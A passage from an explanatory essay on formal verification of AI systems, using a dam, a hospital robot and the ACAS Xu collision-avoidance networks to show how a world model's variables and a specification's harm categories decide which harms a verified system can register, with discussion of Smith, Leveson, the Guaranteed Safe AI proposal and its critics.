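# How world-model variables and harm categories decide which harms a verified AI system can register

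## What it takes for a verified system to register a harm

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system behaves as a written description requires. From the 1960s onwards, computer scientists did this by hand, building a separate proof for each program, which took so much work that they could verify only small ones. A more automatic method, model checking, appeared in 1981. In their lecture *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, three of the method's founders, explain that a computer searches the states that an abstract model of a design can reach, and either confirms that a formal requirement holds or produces a run that breaks it. Makers of chips, communication protocols and device drivers now use model checking.

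Those proofs mostly concern the design itself. Some AI researchers, including Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also want proofs about the consequences of a system's actions. Such a proof needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how those actions change the system's surroundings. Situations in the model differ only in a fixed list of quantities, called *state variables*, such as a water level, a speed or a dose. A *safety specification* uses those variables to state formally which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

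The specification alone sets the standard for judging a verified system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a specification provides the criterion for whether a device works correctly or malfunctions, and without one the question of whether it works would be moot.

A proof of this kind holds relative to the world model. If the model is wrong about how fast a river rises, a town can flood even though the proof is valid, a risk engineers know well. A different problem arises when the proof is sound and the model is accurate in everything it describes, but the harm occurs in some respect the model does not describe. To *register* a harm is to give a different verdict on a system because that harm occurs. The *harm ontology* of a verified system is the set of things that its model and specification can count as harm. Anything outside that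 set has no effect on the proof. The problem is most acute for harms to ecosystems, cultural practices and people's dignity, which engineers do not measure as readily as a speed or a water level.

### A dam with eight situations

Suppose a computer controls how much water a dam releases. Three facts matter: whether the water level behind the dam is high or low, whether the release is high or low, and whether a ceremony is under way on the riverbank below. Together they allow eight possible situations. The engineers include the level and the release in their world model but leave out the ceremony, so the model has four states.

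| Level | Release | Ceremony | Model state | Flood? | Harm to the ceremony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | High level, high release | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | No | High level, high release | Yes | No |
| High | Low | Yes | High level, low release | No | No |
| High | Low | No | High level, low release | No | No |
| Low | High | Yes | Low level, high release | No | Yes |
| Low | High | No | Low level, high release | No | No |
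| Low | Low | Yes | Low level, low release | No | No |
| Low | Low | No | Low level, low release | No | No |

The mapping from the first three columns to the fourth is the *abstraction*. It merges situations that have the same variable values, so the eight situations here form four pairs.

Flooding happens when the release and the level are both high. The engineers can state that exactly, because one model state covers the two situations in which it happens and no others. Harm to the ceremony happens when the release is high while people are on the bank. The engineers cannot state this harm exactly, because each of the two model states with a high release contains one harmful situation and one harmless one. The best they can do is name both states, which covers all four situations with a high release, even though only two are harmful.

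A harm's *outer cover* is the smallest set of model states that includes every case of the harm. Verification tools use the same set, which the survey *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) calls the abstract set of errors and defines as all the abstract states to which at least one erroneous real state maps. For the ceremony, no tighter set is available, because no model state contains only cases of the harm.

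### What an abstraction can express

In general, a harm can be stated exactly in a model only if, whenever the abstraction merges two situations, either both are cases of the harm or neither is.

For the proof, let h(s) be the model state of a real situation s. A specification can only forbid some set A of model states, so it forbids s exactly when h(s) is in A. If the model merges two situations s and t, then h(s) = h(t), so the specification forbids both or neither. If s is harmful and t is not, no choice of A forbids s and allows t.

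The converse also holds. Suppose that situations merged by the model are either all harmful or all harmless, and let A be the harm's outer cover. Any situation whose model state lies in A shares that state with a harmful one, so it is harmful too. The specification therefore forbids the harm and nothing else.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) makes this condition a premise of its method for checking large designs. A formula *respects* an abstraction when it has the same truth value in any two merged states. For requirements about what happens on every possible run, a proof in the small model carries over to the full one if the basic parts of the requirement all respect the abstraction. This is because the small model is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the full model allows, and more. Any mistakes are therefore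 false alarms. The guarantee does not cover a requirement that nobody could write down.

Whether a verified system can register a harm depends on whether the variables in its world model, taken together, distinguish harmful situations from harmless ones. If the abstraction omits that distinction, a better formula or a faster computer cannot make up for it. The model does not need a variable named after the harm. If the ceremony always took place on the same four days of the year, a model with a calendar could state the harm exactly without mentioning a ceremony.

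Using probabilities does not remove the limit either. If the engineers know that one high release in fifty coincides with a ceremony, they can count each high release as a fiftieth of a disturbed ceremony, and the verifier can bound the total. But an operator who times high releases to hit every ceremony can leave the same record of levels and releases as one who avoids every ceremony. Both would get the same score, so the system still does not register the harm.

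### Forbid, ignore or add a variable

A modeller who learns about the ceremony can forbid its outer cover, ignore the harm, or add a variable.

Forbidding the outer cover keeps the proof sound, because a controller that never makes a high release never disturbs a ceremony. But it also rules out the harmless high releases, which are nearly all of them if ceremonies are rare. It can even leave no controller that satisfies the specification. Suppose the specification also forbids low releases while the level is high, because water would come over the top of the dam. When the level is high, a high release floods the valley and a low one overtops the dam. Under the flood and overtopping rules alone, the controller can avoid this situation by making high releases early, while the level is still low. It can't do so if every high release is forbidden to protect the ceremony. In a wet season, low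 releases then let the reservoir fill until the level is high and no permitted action is left.

The verifier would then correctly report that no controller meets the specification. Some rule has to be dropped, and the one with the most false alarms is an obvious candidate.

Ignoring the harm to the ceremony has no effect that a verifier can detect, because the proof about flooding remains just as valid. The proof doesn't record whether anyone considered the ceremony, so a reader of the certificate cannot tell whether someone chose to leave it out or no one knew about it.

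Adding a variable is enough for the model to express the harm. With a yes-or-no variable for the ceremony, the model has eight states, two of which make up the harm, and the controller can hold back a high release until people have left the bank. But each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. In his part of *Model Checking*, Clarke gives the standard example of a counter with n binary digits, which has 2ⁿ states, and notes that no method avoids this growth in the worst case (on a standard assumption in complexity theory). Ten more yes-or-no concerns would take the dam from four states to 4,096. Emerson, in the same lecture, estimates that plain state-by-state search can handle around a million states, a limit that about twenty such variables would reach.

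The number of possible histories grows even faster. In *Limiting Program Verification*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) describes a construction by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in which n independent yes-or-no propositions, followed over m time steps, give 2^(m × n) logically possible histories. Over ten steps, the two-variable dam has about a million of these histories and the three-variable dam about a billion, though the laws of hydraulics rule out many of them.

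Still, the doubling is a weaker reason for leaving out a harm than these figures suggest, because verification engineers rarely list states one by one any more. Clarke and colleagues checked a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which are one-bit memory elements. Their program simplified 144 variables and refined its abstraction three times, after which they found a subtle error in the design. They could have handled one more variable for a riverbank in a check of that size.

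Their procedure also shows where new variables come from. The program starts with a coarse model and splits states only when a false alarm requires it. In their small example, a traffic light goes through red, green and yellow, and the coarse model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The requirement is that the light always turns red again eventually, but the coarse model allows it to stay at "go" forever. The program compares this run with the full model, finds that the light cannot behave this way, and splits the merged state.

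The same procedure could not have discovered a ceremony that appears in neither the program's conditions nor the requirement. The procedure needs a requirement that fails and a fuller model in which to test the failure. Its starting abstraction merges any values that the conditions and the requirement don't distinguish, so the ceremony disappears at the outset and never causes a false alarm. More recent proposals also depend on what people have specified. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction of it for the verifier, partly to detect and correct departures from the intent of their specifications. A harm that this intent doesn't cover would not count as a departure, so someone who knows about the ceremony has to tell the people who write the model.

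### Four ways a harm goes unregistered

A system may fail to register a harm even when its world model has the right variable. One way to find the fault is to trace two situations that differ only in the harm through the system until the difference disappears.

With a *missing variable*, the harm disappears as soon as the world is abstracted into the model. For example, the four-state model leaves out the ceremony, so a high release is the same model state whether or not people are on the bank.

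With a *missing category*, the model captures the difference but the specification does not count it as a harm. Suppose that a low release at a low level leaves the river below the dam too shallow for fish, and they die. The four-state model already has a state for low level with low release, and the harm does not separate any merged pair. The engineers could forbid that state with one line in the specification, but their list of harms includes only flooding and overtopping, so the verifier will keep certifying a controller that leaves the river too shallow for fish.

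An *idle threshold* is harder to spot because the specification does include the harm. Suppose the engineers add a variable for the number of people on the bank and forbid high releases when it exceeds 500, but the ceremony never draws more than 60. The rule holds in every run and never changes a decision. A weight can be idle in the same way. If the controller trades harms off against electricity, and a disturbed ceremony counts for so little that an hour's generation always outweighs it, the controller will act as if the ceremony had a weight of zero.

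A *missing measurement* occurs when the model includes a variable but the system has no way to observe its value. Suppose the model has a yes-or-no variable for the ceremony and the specification has a strict rule about it, but there is no camera on the bank and nobody telephones the control room. The engineers are then left with the same two options as in the four-state model. If they enter "no ceremony" by default, the rule never applies and the harm is ignored. If they require the controller to be safe whether or not a ceremony is under way, they forbid every high release.

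The repair depends on what is missing or idle. Engineers can add a missing category with a line of text, but they have to build a new model to add a missing variable. Fixing an idle threshold requires an argument about how much the harm matters, which no engineer can settle alone. Getting a missing measurement requires equipment or an arrangement with the people who hold the ceremony.

### Smith's moon and Leveson's two models

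The classic statement of the wider problem is Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, which opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted it because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not allowed for.

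In the terms used for the dam, the warning system merged two situations that the category "attack" separates. It reported both missiles and the moonrise as a large attack, so the alarm also went off when there was no attack. The officials reached the right answer from facts outside the system, which had no variable for Khrushchev's travels.

Smith's explanation is that every model is partial. Its builder attends to some features of the world and discards the rest, because no one could calculate anything otherwise. But a computer that lands aircraft or gives drugs acts in the whole world, including the parts its model leaves out. In his example, traffic lights detect cars by their metal, and a cyclist has trouble getting a green light because the bicycle has too little iron to trigger the detector. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but Smith argues that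 there was no theory of how a model relates to the world.

A proof of correctness therefore compares two descriptions, the program and the specification, both written in terms of the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". He saw no reason to think that proving the Thule system correct in 1960 would have revealed that the moon had been overlooked. Simulation would not have helped either, because a simulation also relies on a model.

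Smith uses a toy program to show how easily a specification can omit a category even when every variable is present. The program, which comes with a valid proof, must split a number C into two factors, A and B. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer amends the specification to exclude 1, the program may return −1 and −14. With physical things, the list of exclusions has no obvious end. A buyer who orders a refrigerator by temperature, wattage, price and volume has not ruled out a cold plastic bag, or a model that fires projectiles when the door opens. Human contracts work because common sense fills the gaps, but Smith saw no common sense in the programs of his day.

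Smith wrote that abstraction does a certain violence to its subject. Ladkin thought this overreached, because leaving something out is not the same as getting it wrong. A jacket is red whether or not one also gives its size. This seems right, and it applies to the dam. The proof about flooding is still true even though it leaves out the ceremony, but "proved safe" does not imply "harmless". Ladkin also held that some systems can be proved correct in full, such as a program for a purely mathematical function, and that nobody could judge how well a model fits without some access to the world apart from the model. That last point can reassure an engineer who believes in explicit models, since a person on the riverbank can see what the model lacks and ask for the missing variable to be added.

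Ladkin conceded most of Smith's point about requirements, though. A designer can protect a proof against broken hardware by proving a weaker claim, that either the hardware has failed or the system behaves as required. Ladkin knew of no similar way to protect a proof against a requirement that fails to capture what people wanted, and he called requirements the logical weak point.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, made the same point decades after Smith in her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes alongside Smith's paper, she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She adds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. The last claim is probably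 true, but a safety proof doesn't need a complete model. It needs a model that distinguishes situations where the harms in question occur from situations where they don't, and two variables are enough to do this for flooding at the imaginary dam.

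## How the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal defines harm

Smith and Leveson discussed programs that people write line by line. Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable proofs for AI systems whose inner workings may stay opaque. Their verifier checks each action the system proposes and allows it only if it satisfies the specification in the world model. They call this approach *guaranteed safe* AI. They doubt that testing alone can give the same confidence, and cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

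### Three conditions and two scales

A system counts as guaranteed safe if it meets three conditions. Its specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally decide by deliberating together. Its verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Its world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its surroundings that is "relevant to the safety specification", over-approximating those effects where feasible.

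Dalrymple and colleagues grade methods for building a world model on a scale from 0 to 5 and methods for writing a specification on a scale from 0 to 7. A method with a higher grade would give more safety if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges, going by intuition and preference |
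| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Natural language, with a black-box AI to interpret it |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states |
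| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

None of the levels on the world-model scale depends on how much of the world the model describes. Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, which is roughly a model in which everything that can really happen has a counterpart. A model with a single state, "the world is as it is", meets this requirement because every real event corresponds to a transition from that state to itself. This model never makes a false prediction, but nobody can use it to state any harm. Similarly, the four-state model of the dam could in principle reach level 4 without a variable for the ceremony.

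"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a world model needs enough detail to express the specifications of interest but need not describe everything. The breadth of what a system can register therefore depends on the specification. The paper's second scale, which ranks specifications, measures this breadth unevenly. It rises from "limited" properties at level 3 to "comprehensive" ones at level 6 and to everything at level 7, but level 5 concerns who writes and audits the rules, so a level 5 specification could be narrower than a level 3 one.

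Level 1, which relies on human judges, ranks near the bottom. That makes sense if the aim is a proof, because nobody can prove theorems about a panel's intuitions. But a judge watching the dam might object to a flooded ceremony even if no engineer had listed it as a harm.

At Level 4 of the specification scale, a neural network could learn from examples what people mean by "humiliating", and the logical rules could then refer to its output. But when the verifier applies the network inside the world model, its only input is model states, so it cannot distinguish situations that the world model represents with the same state.

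Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest defining harm through a hypothetical quantity, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This definition gives the harm a variable in the model, but the model still has to predict the group's judgment. Without information about who was on the riverbank, a cautious model would lead the verifier to forbid every high water release, though the engineers would at least notice and ask why.

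### A circle between model and specification

The third condition requires the world model to include whatever matters to the specification. The overview of the architecture also describes the specification as "expressed in terms of the world model", so the specification can mention only what the model includes. Any model and specification that match in this way meet both requirements. The four-state dam model and its rule against flooding do so because the model covers every effect relevant to the rule. Leaving out the ceremony breaks no condition, since the ceremony is irrelevant to a rule about flooding.

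The formal version of the definition, in the paper's second appendix, starts with a set of actions, a set of observations and a set S of world states. A world model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. This version doesn't restrict the choice of S, and it omits the condition about relevant effects. The paper recommends using several world models at once to protect against error. In the formal version these models all share the same S, so they can give different predictions about how the world changes, but they all describe it with the same variables.

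The circle is logically harmless if an informal list of harms comes first. Suppose a hospital's staff write down, in ordinary language, what a robot must never do: give a wrong dose, knock someone over, or let other patients overhear a diagnosis. Modellers choose variables for each item and then write the formal rules, so no step depends on a later one. The paper leaves room for this order, since society's criteria for risk come from outside the model.

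But which harms count then depends entirely on the list, and the definition provides no way to check it. A hospital that forgets to list overheard diagnoses as a harm meets the second and third conditions as well as one that includes them. Collective deliberation might have caught the omission, but the first condition includes it only as an ideal.

A team can also choose its variables before it lists the harms. If it starts from a hospital's existing records of doses, temperatures and lengths of stay, it will tend to look for harms it can state with them. Even when the list of harms comes first, an item can lose part of its meaning when the team formalises it. "Nobody overhears a diagnosis" might become "no patient data leaves the hospital network", and a robot could obey that rule while saying a diagnosis loudly enough for others to hear. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may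 track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Their own sketches of applications show how the list and the model can fail to meet:

- For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification covers accurate diagnosis, insight into causes and effective treatment. The world model covers the human body and environmental factors in disease. The two match, and neither has a place for who hears the diagnosis.
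- For a household robot, the specification says that no harm should come to humans, while the world model covers home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot. Here the list goes further than the model, which has no variable for what happens to a person.
- For a machine that makes DNA, the specification is about human health. A sequence that would wipe out a species of frog and leave people untouched might pass.

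Each of these sketches is only a few lines long, and a real design team would add to them. But people thinking hard about safety wrote them and still left this gap, and a design team would fill it only if someone noticed it. A sketch on stabilising the climate does name the health of ecosystems, so the framework itself does not exclude harms of that kind.

### Harm as a fall below a default

Many specifications will need the word "harm", and the first appendix of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper offers a definition taken from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern is an author of both papers. Philosophers had struggled with defining harm for so long that one of them, Ben Bradley, proposed replacing it with less problematic concepts. Beckers and colleagues reply that an autonomous system, unlike a person, has no informal understanding of harm, so someone has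 to define it explicitly.

They start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that fix how each depends on the others. To ask what would have happened otherwise, an analyst sets one variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. Their addition is an outcome variable, a utility u between 0 and 1 for each of its values, and a *default utility* d, which stands for what the person could normally expect. An action x that led to outcome o harms someone if:

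1. u(o) < d, so the outcome falls below the default; and
2. for some alternative action x′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than a better outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′).

The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, leaving Robin worse off than he might have been. Without a default, this would count as harm. If the default is that Robin gets no clubs, the first condition fails and Batman has not harmed him. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, a higher default seems right, and by that default Batman has harmed him. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip can say the customer harmed him in the United States, but not in a country where tipping isn't customary.

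The second condition also depends on what "caused" means. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits him that would have killed him. A simple test of causation is whether he would have lived without the heart attack. He would not have, so by this test the heart attack did not cause his death. The full definition therefore allows the analyst to hold some variables at their actual values. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. The appendix to the guaranteed-safe paper mentions that causation is more complicated than the simple test, but it uses the simple test.

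A rival account by Richens, Beard and Thompson compares what someone did with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever takes the default action can never do harm. On this account, a doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a terrible, very rare allergic reaction has harmed nobody. The objection seems even stronger for harms to dignity, because institutions can inflict them routinely. If reading diagnoses aloud is standard practice on a ward, using a default action rules out harm in advance, while using a default utility leaves open whether the practice is harmful.

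### A diagnosis read aloud

Suppose a hospital robot has to tell a patient that she has a treatable infection. It could tell her quietly, but it reads the diagnosis aloud in a full ward. She would recover either way.

| Modeller's choice | Utility if told quietly | Utility if read aloud | Default | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome records recovery only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No harm |
| Outcome records recovery and privacy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Harm |
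| Same outcome, lower default | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No harm |
| Same outcome, no weight on privacy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No harm |

In the first row, both actions lead to the same outcome, "recovered", with a utility of 1.0, which is not below the default, and no alternative does better. Once the outcome also records whether the patient's privacy was kept, reading aloud gives 0.8. This is below the default of 1.0, and telling her quietly would have given 1.0, so both conditions hold and the robot's action counts as harming her. If the modeller lowers the default to 0.8, the first condition fails because the utility is no longer below the default. The patient, the ward and the listeners are the same in all four rows.

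The modeller makes three choices, each of which can omit a harm in a different way. Leaving privacy out of the outcome creates a missing variable. Including privacy but giving both outcomes the same utility creates a missing category, because the model records the difference but doesn't count it as bad. Setting the default at 0.8 creates an idle threshold. A modeller could defend that default by saying that people on open wards often overhear things and that patients expect this. The modeller may be right about what patients expect, but a default taken from current practice can prevent the model from registering harms that patients have come to expect.

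Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which other actions are possible. Suppose the designers gave the robot only two options, to read the diagnosis aloud or to say nothing. Saying nothing would leave the patient untreated, with a utility of 0.3. With the default at 1.0, reading aloud does no harm under the simplified test, because the only alternative is worse. The full definition can identify the harm if the model has separate variables for the patient learning her diagnosis and the ward overhearing it. The analyst can then suppose that the robot stayed silent while holding fixed that the patient learned her diagnosis. In that comparison she recovers with her privacy intact, so the robot harmed her. It did not *strictly* harm her, a term Beckers and colleagues reserve for cases where the alternative would not have turned out worse in the end. If the designers add the option of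 speaking quietly, the harm becomes strict.

Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a car. The car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so it gave the car only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more badly. Bob says the car could have alerted him instead, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. Under the manufacturer's model, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, whereas under Bob's model it strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that they disagree about whether alerting Bob should count as an option, but it doesn't settle who is right.

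That is the authors' main defence of their approach. They expect reasonable people to disagree about defaults, for example over euthanasia, and argue that people cannot properly debate these differences without making the causal structure explicit. This seems right about Bob, who was in the car, knows he was injured and can propose another value for a variable. The patient on the ward can do the same if someone shows her the model. Otherwise, she has no way of knowing that her dispute with the hospital is about d.

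Dalrymple and colleagues say that modellers can combine everything into one outcome without loss of generality. This is true for describing outcomes, but giving that outcome a single utility also lets a gain in recovery offset a loss of privacy, which is called *commensuration*. Suppose patients on this ward normally learn their diagnosis late and in private and recover slowly, and the modeller takes this as the default, with a utility of 0.75. A robot that immediately reads a patient's diagnosis aloud brings her a full recovery but a loss of privacy, with a utility of 0.8. The definition registers no harm because 0.8 is above the default, even though the robot could have whispered the diagnosis just as promptly, for a utility of 1.0. A modeller can prevent this by running the test separately on privacy, with its own utilities and default, but has to think of doing so.

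Applying the definition to cultural and ecological harms also requires deciding whose utility counts. The definition concerns harm to an agent, and Beckers and colleagues usually use that agent's own utility function, though they allow others, such as a parent's when a child is refused ice cream. A river has no preferences, so a modeller has to assign its utilities. Deciding whether an action caused harm is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect little trouble in practice because the causal models will have few variables, but such models also leave out a great deal.

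Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that covering utilities and downstream effects in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Young

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the whole approach, cites the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's use of a formal tool on the Perseverance rover's landing system as an example of what engineers can prove today. The proof covered faults in the software's design but not the physical landing on Mars. He thinks the threats people fear most from AI are far too complicated to model. In 2022, researchers simulated twenty minutes of activity in a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and predicting how a new virus affects the body could require simulating years.

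This objection is mainly about accuracy, and it assumes that a safety proof needs a precise prediction. The dam shows that it often doesn't. Dickson's example of a chatbot raises a more serious problem, which is how to choose the variables. Someone who wants to prove that a chatbot's reply will not misinform anyone cannot know whether the user will post it, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Dickson points out that the modeller would not even know which minds to include. A variable for whether a statement is true would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

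In the debate that followed, a programmer who favours verified code argued that it is hard but feasible to prove that software does what its owner wants. To prove that the software threatens nothing else, the programmer added, someone must first know and then encode every way it might harm the rest of the world.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. In a later exchange, he complained that advocates discuss only closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the work is feasible, but invoke current and near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also doubted that anyone could build an over-approximation of the world that was both sound and informative, and asked for a demonstration. His complaint about scope is reasonable,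 because a guarantee for a power grid provides little assurance about a system that talks to people, and many harms to dignity happen in conversation.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the boldest claim, that a complete specification of harm is mathematically impossible. At the first of the argument's four levels, Young notes the same circularity as in the guaranteed-safe definition: nobody can choose the state space without already knowing what harm is, but the definition of harm depends on the state space. At the third, a robot follows every rule but causes psychological harm, and its defenders reply that the system is still "correct" because psychological harm was not among the categories. The makers of a verified system could honestly give the same reply if its specification lacked that category.

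The fourth level contains the theorem. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the classification is. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that whenever harm is external to the system,

I(O; I) < H(O),

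so some uncertainty always remains.

Young offers only a proof sketch, and it assumes its conclusion. By definition, I(O; I) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known, so the inequality only says that some uncertainty remains. The sketch justifies this by stating that O is external and "contains information not present in I", which is the same claim. The only independent support is an analogy, that a map cannot contain all the information about its territory. But a record can fully capture something external to it, as when a logbook records every toss of a coin.

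Suppose the dam's eight situations are equally likely. Flooding occurs in two of them, so its entropy, H(O), is about 0.81 bits. The model state determines whether there is a flood, so the mutual information is also 0.81 bits, and the ratio of mutual information to entropy, which Young calls the safety-capability ratio, is 1. Harm to the ceremony also occurs in two of the eight situations, so it has the same entropy. But the release is high in half of the situations, and the model state then leaves a 50% chance of harm to the ceremony. This uncertainty reduces the mutual information by 0.5 bits, to 0.31 bits, and the ratio is about 0.38. Young holds that a ratio below 1 is inevitable for all real systems, but in this example the ratio is below 1 only for harm to the ceremony, which the model state does not fully determine.

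Young could fairly answer that the dam is a toy example and that people disagree about what counts as harm in a way they don't about floods. In medical triage, for example, treating five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient may each "minimise harm", depending on what one means. But disagreement about a word is a different quantity from uncertainty about which situations fall under it. Young proposes to estimate H(O) from how much people disagree when they label cases. If everyone agreed on every label, that estimate would be zero, while the classification itself could still have a full bit of entropy. The argument still offers a plausible warning backed by good examples, but it doesn't prove that a particular harm will always be left out of a specification.

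### Ammann's replies and the missing variable

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has answered the critics at length. She considers many of their reservations reasonable and does not claim the approach will solve every problem in AI safety. Three of her replies concern whether a verified system can register a harm.

Ammann answers the worry about accuracy with sound over-approximation. A world model can guarantee that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value, and a proof that relies only on the bound is still valid. She applies the same approach to viruses. Instead of simulating a body, one could check each protein that a virus codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect a person. This test forbids more than the harmful cases, including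 some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that.

In the ward example, over-approximation works well if the model has a variable for the number of people within earshot. When the robot cannot count them, the verifier allows for any number, and the robot has to whisper. Without that variable, there is no range of values to allow for, because over-approximation adds possible paths between the model's states but does not add states.

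Allowing for errors in the model doesn't extend the guarantee to unlisted harms either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps will satisfy its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step and a hundred steps, that lower bound is about 90%. It applies only to the rules in the specification, so if privacy isn't among them, it doesn't measure the chance that privacy will be protected.

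Ammann responds to the worry that nobody can specify human values by arguing that nobody has to. Engineers can instead specify which parts of the state space a system may enter in a particular setting, which is far easier than writing down everything people care about. For the hospital robot, the limits might cover its speed, its distance from the beds and the doses it can dispense, but it could still read a diagnosis aloud without violating any of them.

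Tighter limits might still prevent the harm by accident. A rule that the robot may communicate only through a bedside screen would protect the patient's privacy even if the designers meant it to reduce noise. This is an advantage of narrow permissions over long lists of prohibitions, because a permission can also exclude harms that nobody has thought of. But the screen rule helps because it happens to restrict something that accompanies the harm, and the designers cannot tell which of their limits do that for harms they have not imagined.

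Her third reply is a runtime monitor, which compares the system's observations with the world model's predictions and switches control to a more cautious backup when they differ. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend one. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

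But a monitor can compare only quantities that it observes and the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts the patient's temperature and her date of discharge. She recovers on schedule and every reading matches, so the monitor does not intervene. It would detect the harm only if this changed something it compares, for example if the patient was so upset that her blood pressure jumped or she stopped answering the robot's questions. At the dam, people on the riverbank do not change the level of the reservoir, so the monitor would detect no mismatch.

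Ammann recommends the approach only for domains that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. One reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, and limiting the scope is a sensible way to avoid having to. However, a system confined to a well-understood domain can still cause harm outside it. For example, the hydraulics of a dam are very well understood, but a system that operates the dam could still disrupt a ceremony on the riverbank.

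A smaller suggestion of hers comes closer to addressing the problem. AI tools could search a draft specification for gaps by generating consequences that would surprise the people who wrote it. Cases that a tool builds from the model's own variables cannot include a missing variable, but a person reading them may notice what is missing. For example, a case might read "diagnosis delivered, patient informed, 14:05", and a nurse who knows what the ward is like at that time may ask who else was listening.

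## Aircraft collision avoidance with a verified neural network

Ammann advised starting with domains that science understands well, and keeping two aircraft apart is close to an ideal example. The geometry is simple, and nobody disputes that a collision is bad. The best-known verified neural networks were also built for this problem. They are a set of 45 small networks that researchers made as an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

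The prototype uses seven variables to tell one encounter from another:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction of the other aircraft, as an angle from the drone's own heading
- the other aircraft's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the other aircraft's speed
- the time until the two lose their vertical separation
- the last advisory the system gave

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns of 3 degrees per second).

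*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes where the networks came from. Engineers had calculated a score for each advisory at each point on a grid over the seven variables. Even after they thinned the grid to 120 million points, the table took up more than two gigabytes, and a version for older certified flight computers would have to fit in about 120 megabytes. A neural network could reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes, but computing them took 50 times as long as looking them up. The researchers therefore divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network turns the other five variables into five scores.

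### Ten properties and ten days of computing

Simulating millions of encounters cannot rule out a bad advisory in an encounter that falls between the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted proofs that cover every value in a range.

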